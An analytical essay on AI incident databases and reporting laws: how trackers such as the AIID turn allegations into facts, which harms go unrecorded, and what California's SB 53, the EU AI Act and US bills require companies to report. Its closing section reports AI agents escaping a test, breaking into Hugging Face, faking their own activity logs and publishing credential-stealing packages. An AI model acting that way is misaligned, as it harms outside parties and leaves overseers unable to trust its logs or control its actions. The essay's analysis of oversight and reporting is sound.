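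In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious case citations in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got there. She told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), which carries an article by the news service newswire.nz.

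The company Axis Intelligence then listed the case in its LLM Production Incident Tracker, one of 48 supposedly documented incidents. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. The case should not have been listed, because Axis's own published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

Axis screens cases with a text-matching rule and a model that must produce an exact quotation from the document, and its editors can also enter cases themselves. newswire.nz could not determine which of these let the case in, and had no response from Axis. Requiring a quotation guards well against invented evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the quotation supports the label. A search for "generative artificial intelligence" would find the lawyer's denial as easily as a confession. newswire.nz reported on only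 this entry, so one wrong entry among 48, or about 2%, isn't an estimate of the tracker's error rate.

The AIID's rules, which require at least one source to establish that AI was involved, would probably keep *State v. Smith* out. But its guide's template for titles about legal filings ends "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors", with no hedge, while the templates for technical failures and algorithmic decisions include "Reportedly" or "Allegedly". An editor who followed the legal template too literally could repeat Axis's mistake.

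In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a brief in a divorce appeal, *Prososki v. Regan*, dismissed the appeal and referred the husband's lawyer, Greg Lake, for discipline. The judges wrote that the opposing party "asserts" that generative AI produced the brief's false citations. According to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026), Lake denied using AI, even though 57 of the brief's 63 citations had errors. His denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, and an earlier case in the same court is a reason for caution.

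The court did not believe Lake's explanations for the errors. Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026) quotes the court's view in its headline. But rejecting his explanations did not establish that AI wrote the brief, which the court called only "potentially AI-generated".

Jimenez (2026), in *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI Hallucinations in Divorce Brief*, reports that Lake later admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI. The account is second-hand, published on a divorce-law website and citing a local television station. If it is right, the obvious inference in *Prososki* was correct and the denial was false. The inference is weaker in *State v. Smith*, because two bad citations could have come from elsewhere, such as another lawyer's unchecked draft.

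Trackers of court citations must decide how to record such cases. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* lists the AI tool as "unspecified" and adds that Lake denied using one while the other side asserted that he had. This works well because readers can see that the attribution is disputed. But the same website's Nebraska page calls the case the country's "most consequential AI enforcement action" to date. It also quotes the court's statement that a lawyer's duties are the same "whether using AI or not", which suggests that the court did not need to decide whether Lake had used AI in order to punish him.

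Charlotin's much larger list includes unconfirmed cases, with good reason. Lawyers have an incentive to deny using AI, and language models are now a very common source of invented citations, so a list that required an admission would miss many real examples. But his total therefore combines confirmed and inferred cases, and anyone who quotes it as the number of times AI misled a court overstates what the courts established.

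### Tags, counts and headlines

Even a carefully worded entry loses its hedges when someone shortens it, most simply in a headline. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) quotes the court's phrase "potentially AI-generated" but drops "potentially" from the headline. News Channel Nebraska fit "alleged AI use" into its own headline, so the need for brevity hardly justifies the omission.

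AIID editors also make mistakes. In a January 2025 copy of the database, the title of Incident 863, about a Texas teenager, contains "Allegedly", but the first sentence of the description says his mother was suing Character.ai "after discovering that" its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. "Discovering" implies that this was true, so the sentence presents her allegation as fact. The second sentence goes back to "The lawsuit alleges".

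A hedge can also apply to the wrong claim. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 951*, the Japanese version of an entry about chatbots that allegedly posed as therapists, draws on the same Florida death as Incident 826. In its English description, the 14-year-old "reportedly died by suicide after interacting with an AI therapist". The word "reportedly" applies to the death, which is undisputed, as well as to the nature of the chatbot, which Incident 826 describes as a fictional character. The editors' note explains that the two entries overlap, but a count of entries would still include the death twice.

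Tags have even less room for caution. On the page for Incident 826, the word "Alleged" precedes the list of parties. On the AI Incident Database's *Sewell Setzer III* page, the same incident appears under the heading "Incidents Harmed By", without that word. The Japanese version also lists the boy as a deployer of the chatbot. The AIID's broad definition of a deployer may explain this, but a reader unfamiliar with the database would take it to mean that he operated the product that allegedly harmed him.

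The machine-made labels on Incident 826 list "AI" as the entity responsible and "Unintentional" as the intent. The full definition of the entity category is whatever is "presented as" the main cause of the risk, so the label accurately summarizes the coverage. But it will mislead anyone who sees it alone in a spreadsheet and takes it as a conclusion about cause.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative labels a chart in its tracker "Alleged Developers", but its notes on the chart describe incidents as "attributed to" OpenAI. Almost half of the incidents have no known developer. The initiative titles its introduction to the tracker *How is AI harming us?*, which presupposes that AI has caused harm. On that page it credits the AIID's makers with "ensuring the quality of the dataset", although they say that they do not adjudicate every factual claim. The initiative gives a better warning on its *Incident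 Timeline*, where it says that the reports vary in quality and reliability and that some machine labels will be wrong.

Atherton and McGregor describe the contents of the AIID as "publicly documented allegations". *Safety Incidents*, a small dashboard that takes its data from the AIID, labels them "Documented safety incidents", omitting that they are allegations. Users can sort the incidents by provider and by the safety techniques that "failed or were bypassed". Sorting by failed technique also presumes a technical cause that many of the underlying reports cannot establish.

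The caution can get lost without anyone acting in bad faith, because each step removes a word or two to fit a heading, a column or a chart. A separate field for the claim's status would preserve that information when someone discards the description.

### The case against waiting for verdicts

A database could avoid most of these problems by recording only what courts and regulators have found. The usual objection is that this would delay warnings for years and leave out every case that settles. The Setzer case supports that objection. It settled without a verdict almost two years after the death, so a database of findings would still have no entry for it.

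Character.AI announced new safety measures for users under 18 in October 2024, the day after Garcia filed her lawsuit and about seven months before the first major ruling. A parent, a regulator or a rival company could already have learned from the allegation without knowing how a jury would decide the case. A rule that excluded settled cases would also let defendants with enough money keep their names out of the record by settling.

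This is a strong argument for recording allegations, but it does not justify stating them as facts. The AIID had a hedged entry on the case by January 2025. The word "Allegedly" did not delay the warning or make it less specific, and AIM's categorical explanations did not make it any earlier.

Recording an allegation early can harm the accused. Readers may remember the company's name and forget that the claim was only an allegation, particularly in a database where lawsuits are easier to find than private complaints. How fair the record is then depends on whether the compiler revisits an entry when the facts change.

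### Corrections and removals

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to correct errors openly and not to change what an incident covers without adding a note. Editors should rewrite the description only if new information changes the account of the event, the harm or the AI system's role. They can record other developments in the notes, as they did for the Setzer settlement, but these notes are optional. Each entry has a "View History" link. The guide does not mention a public list of removed entries, which would let outsiders see how often the database withdraws a claim and why.

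The wording rules cover allegations, admissions, settlements and findings of a violation, but they also have a gap: they don't cover a ruling that the AI system did not cause the harm. If a court accepts that AI was involved but clears the company, the editor has to choose the wording, and could keep "allegedly" in the title and add the ruling as a note. A reader who saw only the title would not learn that the court had cleared the company.

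The OECD has planned to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and submissions from the public to AIM. The rulings and decisions would provide official findings to compare with press coverage. The OECD would also need to start rewriting old summaries, because filing a ruling under a summary written two years earlier would not correct the summary.

Corrections can be slow on specialist trackers as well. Legal AI Governance's entry on *Prososki* records Lake's denial but not his reported admission. Axis Intelligence may have acted faster on *State v. Smith*. When newswire.nz checked on 7 December, three days after the judgment, the tracker's navigation menu showed a total of 47 incidents, although its main table still had 48.

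## Which events get recorded and which do not

A database that relies on published reports misses any harm that nobody noticed or nobody connected to AI. Recorded events differ from unrecorded ones in fairly predictable ways, although researchers have measured only some of the differences.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The paper gives no numbers for the filters, so the pass rates below are invented. They cover 1,000 dramatic events, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, and 1,000 quiet ones, such as a scoring model wrongly turning down a loan application.

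| Filter | What has to happen | Dramatic: pass rate | Dramatic: events left | Quiet: pass rate | Quiet: events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | 0.9 | 900 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 0.9 | 810 | 0.3 | 150 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 0.9 | 729 | 0.6 | 90 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.7 | 510 | 0.1 | 9 |
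| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.8 | 408 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 0.9 | 367 | 0.9 | 4 |

Each filter applies only to events that passed the previous one, so the pass rates multiply. The dramatic events are about 90 times as likely as the quiet ones to enter the database, even though the largest gap at any single filter (disclosure) is sevenfold.

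Suppose a database records 367 of every 1,000 dramatic events and about 4 of every 1,000 quiet ones, and that quiet events are ten times as common. For every 1,000 dramatic events and 10,000 quiet ones, it would hold 367 dramatic events and about 40 quiet ones. About 90% of its entries would be dramatic, even though about 91% of the events were quiet. Fixing one stage of reporting wouldn't help much. If people disclosed quiet events as readily as dramatic ones, the database would still hold only 28 of every 1,000 quiet events, because most are lost before anyone has anything to disclose.

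Multiplying the pass rates is accurate only if each rate is based on events that passed the earlier filters, and if the events in a group are reasonably alike. Averaging the two groups' pass rates for each filter and multiplying the averages would give 147 entries from the 2,000 events in the table, but the correct number is 371. A single capture rate for all "AI incidents", built from guesses about each filter, could easily be wrong by that much or more.

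Nearly all incidents of a given kind can be missing from a database solely because nobody attributes them to AI. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for AI-enabled cyberattacks that caused data breaches at large financial organisations. The search found one entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. Verizon, a telecoms company that gathers breach data from investigators, police and insurers, counted 117 breaches at such organisations in the first year and 50 in the second. These breaches had been detected and recorded, but no available source shows which of them involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assume that practically every sophisticated attacker now uses AI. If so, most of the 167 breaches involved AI, but the AIID has only three entries for such breaches, though at least one entry covers several attacks.

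The paper also ranks kinds of event by how likely they are to be recorded. The most likely are sudden, novel harms in which the role of AI is obvious and the victim speaks English, has resources and complains loudly. One case near the bottom is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone pointing out the pattern. The ranking is a judgement, not a measurement, but it comes from people who know the material. One of them, McGregor, runs the AIID and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its gaps.

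### What a lawsuit changes

A lawsuit makes an event more likely to be recorded. The complaint, the document that opens a case, is a public record with dates, named parties and a story that a reporter can use, and AIID editors prefer this kind of source. But a lawsuit can't help anyone detect the harm or attribute it to AI, because somebody has to do both before they can sue.

In the invented example, if every quiet event that passed detection and attribution led to a public complaint, recording and disclosure would be certain. If capture were also as likely as for a dramatic event, the database would hold 108 of the 1,000 quiet events, far more than 4 but well short of 367.

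Mengesha and colleagues rate litigated cases of algorithmic bias as only moderately likely to be included in incident databases, below a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates, because it can be difficult to attribute the harm to an AI system or get it disclosed. For example, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

Publicised wrongful arrests based on mistaken facial recognition matches reveal little about the unpublicised ones. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in each year from 2022 to 2024. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AIID found six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, so the database seems to capture the known cases well, unless the language model used in the search matched entries too loosely. But both lists contain only arrests that led to a lawsuit or press coverage. State and local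 police account for most police use of facial recognition in the United States, and nobody systematically counts their searches.

People who sue are also unusual among people with a grievance. The likely damages have to justify the cost of a lawyer, and the defendant has to be able to pay. An American lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will probably take a claim over a death before one over an unfairly suspended account. Many companies' terms of service require private arbitration, which leaves no public complaint.

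Settlement filters cases further between the complaint and the verdict. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein, describes how this happens. Suppose a successful claim is worth J. The plaintiff puts the chance of success at p, the defendant puts it at d, and a trial would cost the two sides C more in total than a settlement. The plaintiff will accept anything above pJ minus their own extra costs, and the defendant will pay anything up to dJ plus theirs. They can agree on a figure unless (p − d) × J is greater than C. With $1 million at stake and $300,000 in extra costs, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of success is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

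The two sides in a lawsuit rarely disagree much about a clear case, so clear cases tend to settle and trials consist mostly of close ones. In Priest and Klein's model, if both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances accurately, plaintiffs win about half of all trials, however strong or weak the disputes were as a group. The share of trials that AI companies lose would then be almost useless for estimating how often they are at fault.

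The assumption of equal stakes is doubtful here, because one precedent could affect hundreds of other claims against the same company. The company therefore has a reason to settle cases it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win, which would push the plaintiffs' success rate below half. The Setzer case fits this pattern, since the companies settled after failing to have it dismissed, but one case is very weak evidence.

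A researcher who kept only incidents with an official finding would have a sample shaped by who sues and by which cases last until a ruling. The AIID avoids most of the second effect because it doesn't wait for a verdict. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a lawsuit over an incident already in the database is added to the existing entry, so litigation raises the count only for events that would otherwise have been left out.

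### Drama and novelty

In *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of 962 AIID incidents, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn that the press favours surprising or controversial events. This is almost certainly right, but it is hard to measure from the database alone. Richards and colleagues decided against using the number of articles attached to an entry as a measure of public interest after talking to one of the AIID's main submitters, who would stop adding articles when they contained nothing new or when time ran out.

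*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID with the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", controlling for the spread of deepfake software and for trends over time. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents. This result is suggestive at best, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.121) and the cause could run the other way, since a shocking deepfake makes people search for the word.

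There is better evidence from aviation that rare events attract more coverage. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines official accident records from several countries, cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent. AI harms may instead be becoming more frequent while each attracts less interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, identifies two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. According to the paper, underreporting is probably much the larger problem, but neither bias is measured.

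Tesla crashes show how incidents can go unrecorded once they become familiar. The first death in a car running on Autopilot, in 2016, drew both news coverage and sociological research. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reports that volunteers submitted thirteen incidents to the AIID in May and June 2023. One was a federal investigation into crashes linked to Autopilot, which by then numbered more than 736. Some of those crashes have their own entries, but most were presumably too ordinary for anyone to submit.

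Fraud is even more ordinary. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID entries for 2025 that matched deepfake investment scams in which Americans lost money. That year, about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. One entry can cover many victims, and some of those complaints may not have involved a deepfake, so 21 out of 4,400 isn't the share of cases that the database records. The FBI's figure is also far too low, because older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private consumer organisation).

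### Language and region

By May 2024 the AIAAIC repository had 905 incidents, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted by country in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The United States accounted for 46.9%, the United Kingdom for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, for 2.3%. A fair test of whether the repository underrepresents some countries would compare each country's share of incidents with its share of AI use rather than population, because Americans adopted many AI systems early and American companies built a lot of them. But figures for AI use are much less reliable than those for population.

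Agarwal and Nene list the eight websites with the most reports in the AIID, led by the *Guardian* with 143, the *Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94. All eight are British, American or international outlets that publish mainly in English. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's media reports as almost exclusively English. Some contributors now use machine translation to find cases in other languages, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but most submit an article they happened to read.

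The reading habits of a small group affect which incidents the AI Incident Database records. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of its incidents. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suggested that this cluster may reflect the interests of the few editors who submitted many of the reports. If one of those editors had followed the Indonesian or Nigerian press, the database might include more incidents from those countries.

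Part of the regional bias arises earlier, in news coverage. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Nobody has produced a similar figure for AI incidents. But if newsrooms underreport distant deaths that heavily, they are unlikely to do better with distant victims of a faulty benefits algorithm.

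AIM should be less affected by the language problem because its news supplier covers many languages, but it still depends on a news outlet having reported the event.

### Famous companies

At least one of 16 big technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tesla and ByteDance, appears as developer or deployer in 35% of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. Tesla crashes alone accounted for 41 incidents. In Agarwal and Nene's earlier count of deployers, Tesla came first with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28.

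These numbers don't establish a bias towards famous names. The same companies have billions of users, and 35% might be less than their share of all contact between people and AI systems. Reporters have good reasons to prefer famous companies, since readers recognise the name and a headline about an obscure software supplier needs explaining. An editor can also identify a famous company more easily. Both effects would inflate the 35% figure, but nobody knows by how much.

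Driverless-car crashes can be used to test whether a company's fame affects which incidents get recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Waymo accounted for 68% of the automated-driving crash reports that American companies had to file with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. If editors and reporters paid extra attention to Waymo because it is well known, its share of the AI Incident Database's entries for similar crashes over the same period should be higher than 68%. If its share were lower, fame would probably matter less than people assume, at least for car crashes.

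### Slow and diffuse harms

A harm that builds up over months, or affects many people slightly, may never produce an event with a date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example.

Mengesha and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to estimate how many incidents go unrecorded. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with American users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates rely on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on its published data on how well its models respond. They assume that other companies' chatbots and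 users behave similarly.

Most of these conversations presumably ended without injury, despite the bad answers, and the estimate depends heavily on one company's data. Both of the 2024 entries concerned suicides. Of the twelve from 2025, six concerned suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in individual people, three reported safety tests, and three described a broader pattern. One of those last three relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users. The editors could record a harm spread across many users because the company had published a number, which gave them a document and a date.

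Collecting more news didn't solve the problem. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AIID had six, though the comparison is rough because the two searches used different filters.

Some diffuse harms do get recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges three databases, and one of the incidents is a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The harm happened outside the English-speaking world and involved no dramatic moment. But Google is one of the best-known companies in the world, and the victims were news organisations, which are unusually good at getting a complaint published.

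### A check against mandatory crash reports

The best way to measure what a database misses is to compare it with a fuller list of the same kind of event. California has such a list for driverless cars, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, even if the press doesn't cover it.

Abraham and colleagues set 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles beside 793 of these collision reports. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a delay of two months raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. (The paper gives the length of this period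 as 85 months, but its dates span 74.)

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the AIID showed no such fall. The average number of incidents in the AIID was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the rise was too small to be statistically significant.

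The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two series cover different events. The DMV's reports come only from companies testing in California, whereas the AIID's incidents come from many places and include some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. A robotaxi collision in which another car hits it from behind at a red light belongs in the DMV's list but might fail the AIID's but-for test. For the same reasons, dividing 75 by 793 does not give a capture rate.

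Small monthly counts also lower the correlation. If California averaged 11 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID held a random tenth of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.45. A low figure was therefore likely even without any bias towards dramatic crashes, although 0.123 is low enough to suggest that sparse data isn't the whole explanation.

No published study appears to match AIID entries one by one to mandatory crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's national data, which contain 537 qualifying crashes of automated vehicles for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but only to estimate crash rates. They had an authoritative count, so they saw no need to look up the same crashes in the AIID.

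The matching would not be very difficult. NHTSA's records have 137 fields, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), including the city, the time and what the vehicle hit. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of automated-vehicle crashes, has already combined NHTSA and California reports with news and social media, using manual checks to deal with duplicate and unverified records. A researcher could proceed as follows:

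1. Take one year of NHTSA reports and merge those that describe the same crash.
2. Have two people who haven't seen the AIID's entries decide which crashes meet its definition of an incident. This separates events that the database missed from events that it was right to leave out.
3. Search the AIID for each remaining crash by company, place and date. The search should include the text of attached reports, because one entry may cover several crashes.
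4. Calculate the share found, separately for deaths, injuries and property damage, and for each company and city.
5. Reverse the search, and look for AIID entries that should have a mandatory report but don't.

If 40 of the 537 crashes appeared in the AIID, the capture rate would be 7.4%, give or take about two percentage points. The breakdown by severity would be more useful than the total. If the AIID included nearly all the fatal crashes but few of the minor ones, that would confirm the bias towards dramatic events and show how large it is. Researchers could then use the overlap between the two lists to estimate statistically how many crashes both had missed.

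Mandatory registers have gaps too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that NHTSA's reports may at first be incomplete or unverified, and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. Even in aviation, only 57% of the 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to a working paper that *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites.

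A capture rate for driverless cars also couldn't be applied to other AI systems without adjustment. The rate for serious crashes is probably higher than for most other AI incidents, because driverless cars operate in public, need permits, and belong to an industry that reporters follow closely, none of which is true of hiring and lending software.

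## Why companies and governments report so little

The companies that run AI systems have the logs and complaints, and employ engineers who can work out what went wrong, but they rarely publish any of this information. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that the AIID's founders called their organisation a "Collaborative" because they expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too, but that eight years after he began the work, they mostly do not do so.

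### Records that plaintiffs can use

McGregor's explanation of why companies report so little starts with tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries. A claim requires a harm, which an incident record documents. In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Suppose a company logs 40 conversations in which its chatbot gave dangerous answers to suicidal users, and records the cause of each. Its engineers need that log to fix the model. But if a user dies by suicide a year later, the family's lawyers can obtain the log and argue that the company knew of the danger.

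The legal risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. McGregor also points to the Character.AI settlement and to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. If courts treat AI systems as products that can be defective, the companies that best understand AI failures will have the strongest reason not to record them.

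Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. Plaintiffs can demand these records too, so the milder label probably protects a company less than its staff might hope.

The argument is plausible, but McGregor doesn't name a company that stopped keeping incident records on legal advice, and outsiders would rarely hear of such a decision. Liability also can't be the whole explanation. Drug makers face product liability suits too, but they report side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration because the law requires it. AI companies may not volunteer reports because they fear lawsuits, but that fear doesn't explain why so few laws require them to report.

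McGregor has a political explanation for the lack of reporting. Governments have long collected data on security flaws, for example through the CVE system, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Companies accept this because it helps them protect their own systems. But a register of harms would help people sue them, so they have good reason to oppose it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to publish data on product hazards, and that power is still contested.

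### McGregor's advice and the objection to it

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. For example, the lawyers might write that a chatbot must end a role-play when the user mentions self-harm, without describing the user whose case prompted the requirement. He is working with an organisation called Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

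This could make products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public record. The method may also hide less than companies would like, because American law generally protects confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts. Where it does work, an injured person would find it harder to learn what the company knew.

He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity. But most harms to ordinary people involve no security breach. A security register would omit Sewell Setzer's death, the Dutch benefits scandal and the wrongful arrests that followed mistaken facial recognition matches. It would also omit nearly every case of a hiring or lending model unfairly rejecting applicants, which public databases already tend to miss.

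McGregor answers that the rest can follow later, but nothing obliges a government to take that second step. He and Kathrin Grosse have also argued, in a piece for the OECD, that the security and safety communities have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one community's norms on the other slows adoption. If so, a register designed for security may be a poor foundation for one that covers chatbots and benefits algorithms.

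Still, he is probably right about which data companies will share. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

### What the laws require

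| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Threshold | Deadline | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | In force, with amendments under discussion |
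| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No publication required | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | A "serious incident" | At most 15 days after becoming aware | No publication required | Duties for high-risk systems postponed |
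| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Annual reports from the office | Enacted, with duties due to start in January 2027 |
| H.R. 9333 (US Congress) | Anyone who chooses to, through a programme run by NIST | Any AI flaw, harmful or not | None | Still to be decided | A bill |

The threshold matters most, because it determines whether the other rules apply at all. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

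- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm, where such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control;
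- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A chatbot's role in one teenager's suicide, a wrongful arrest or a false legal citation would probably fit none of these. Before passing the bill, legislators also limited a duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined.

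A report under California's SB 53 only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. Updates are optional. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, because legislators found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the law works. An annual summary that lists no incidents could mean that nothing qualified or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

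New York's original bill went further than California's by requiring reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm. The enacted law seems closer to California's, since KPMG's comparison of the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois gives a single definition of a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

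The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so it comes closest to covering the harms that a security register would omit. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 55 applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure companies worried about regulators, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

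The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9333, imposes no duty to report. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced the bill with two colleagues on 18 June 2026. Two days later she offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For actual incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider voluntary tracking and assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

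The bill fits McGregor's advice well because a company can report a flaw without documenting an injury, although a plaintiff could still use the report to show that the company knew of a defect. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make reporting mandatory. According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by models to evade human oversight.

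### Two tests of the thresholds

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to the test. A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

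That is easy to understand for the first three categories, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable, because some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a developer would also have to conclude that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that no developer can confidently make such a judgement.

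Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether training the model mainly responsible took more than 10^26 operations, so it is also unclear whether the law applied to it. Some leading models fall below that limit. Most Claude models released in 2026 did, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), so an incident involving one of them might not be reportable in California, however serious it was.

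OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the breach, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and the only listed result that might fit is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also may not cover models that a company has never put on the European market, and the main model in the breach was internal.

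OpenAI reported a later incident to the EU but not one in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company may have left out the earlier incident partly because of how it interpreted an ambiguous definition.

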